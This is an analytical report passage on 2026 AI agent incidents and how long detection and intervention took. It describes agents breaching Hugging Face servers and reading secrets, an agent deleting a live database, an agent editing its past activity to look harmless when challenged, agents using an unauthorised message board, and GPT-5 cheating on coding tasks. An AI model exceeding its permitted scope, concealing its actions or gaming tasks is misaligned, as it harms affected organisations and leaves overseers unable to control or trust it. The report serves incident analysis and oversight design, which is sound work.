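It was Hugging Face that ended the intrusion into its systems, not OpenAI, which was running the agents. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the activity it had discovered a day earlier was part of the same attack. By that time, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's systems, where they were still active on 19 July.

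OpenAI had plenty of time to prevent the worst of this. Hugging Face dates the first action it could recover to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, at least 45 hours before the agents entered its live systems. If someone at OpenAI had noticed that action, they could have taken a whole day to stop the agents and still been in time.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will now alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions during the attack. If the agents spread these evenly over 9 to 13 July, they took at least about 75 every half hour. But the 30 minutes start only when OpenAI detects a problem, which took about ten days in July.

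Most of the AISI episode also passed before anyone noticed. A technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) dates the agents' activity to 25 to 28 July. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that monitoring then flagged unusual traffic leaving AISI's research systems, and the institute halted the evaluation and isolated the affected systems. Earlier detection could have shortened the episode by days, while an instant response to the alert would have shortened it by no more than about 2%.

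The attempts failed, partly because an outside software maintainer rejected code that an agent had submitted. According to Scientific American, the agent had edited its earlier activity to appear harmless when someone challenged it. AISI knows of no harm to anyone from the attempts.

In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to detect what its agent had done, and the public learned of it 44 days after that. Such a fault can go undetected for longer than any payment hold or other delay a company might reasonably impose.

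### Deleted data

The database deletion is the only one of Bouke's 22 incidents that happened in ordinary use. The agent had permission to change a live system and carried on when it should have stopped. Without times for the deletion and the user's response, we can't tell whether a faster user could have saved the data. A deletion can finish within seconds, so this one may well have been too fast for anyone watching to stop.

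Near misses tell us more about what works. In one at Anthropic's own offices, the company says, Claude Code tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 software containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Lee and colleagues report that a cybersecurity team at IBM flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that contains all the others. They don't say how close the agent came to succeeding.

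Backups also help because they extend the time to harm. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days, its staff have about a month to notice a missing file before the last good copy disappears. This works only if the agent can't delete the backups too.

### What the incident audit found

Bouke's audit covers 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. It applies Bouke's model of repeated attempts, in which each attempt leads to authorised completion, a safe stop, an out-of-scope action or another attempt.

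In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let the agent affect things outside its permitted scope. The other two were experiments that kept the effects inside a test environment. In 19 incidents, the agent had open internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to 13 reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help.

These figures are a good reason to check an agent's permissions and network access, but they don't show that environments usually let out-of-scope actions through, because a blocked attempt often leaves no incident to report. Evaluations that record blocked attempts give a better idea of how often environments stop these actions. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, where the environment stopped far more of the attempts, agents made them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded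 in only three.

Impossible tasks seem especially risky. OpenAI's evaluation contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A supervisor with limited time would therefore do well to watch agents that have been failing at the same task for a while.

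Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop may also help. In one benchmark with contradictory coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The way to stop has to work, however. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a configuration error made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. Companies usually test whether a person can stop the agent, but they should also test that the agent's own command for ending a task works.

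None of the 102 evaluations in the audit records enough to estimate the whole model, and most don't show how stopping and overstepping compete. Eighty-seven record out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's rules, but only 26 treat safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 do both. Seventy-nine don't separate running out of attempts from failure, even though an agent that has run out of attempts might have gone out of scope on the next one.

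In the audit, two readers agreed only 55% of the time on whether an incident's task could have been completed within its permitted scope, mostly because the reports were unclear.

### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It rates loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. Some studies support the concern, but none scored highly on external validity, or how well a result holds outside the experiment.

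The review covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, so the incidents of summer 2026 are new evidence. They are more realistic than most experiments because the agents at OpenAI and AISI targeted real organisations. But OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards. The company reports, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often products in ordinary use will compromise infrastructure, although they strongly support the conclusion that agents can.

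Uuk and colleagues also leave out passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, although much of the data on approvals concerns that kind of loss.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI sounded more alarmed in its brief on agents and the loss of human control. According to Bouke, the panel treated the Hugging Face attack as an early warning and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. This is consistent with Uuk and colleagues' cautious verdict, because one serious case can justify a warning without being enough to estimate how likely another is.

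### What the records leave out

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs without incidents, which almost none of the incident reports include. AISI is an exception, and reported incidents in ten of 122 runs (8%). But the models had their safety filters switched off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable, so this rate is weak evidence of the risk from an agent that files invoices.

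Like the AI Incident Database, the published reports are more likely to cover dramatic cases than faults that somebody caught early. Developers also watch their tests more closely than most companies watch their everyday software, which may help explain why 21 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit come from testing or training. There could be many more serious incidents in ordinary use than the one in the audit.

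Even detailed investigations can miss the period that would be most useful for understanding why detection took so long. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore doesn't cover the following six days, before OpenAI discovered the activity in its own systems.

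Records rarely give complete intervention times. Most reports on incidents in evaluations don't give the date of detection. Bouke proposes that every report include the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. To measure controllability, reports would also need the times when someone decided to stop the agent and when the stop took effect. Dates alone are too coarse for most agents, since a payment or a deletion can become final within minutes.

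Even with complete times for every known incident, detection would look faster than it is, because the record leaves out faults nobody has noticed. An average detection time calculated on 1 August 2026 would have left out the Australian case, which OpenAI didn't discover until ten days later.
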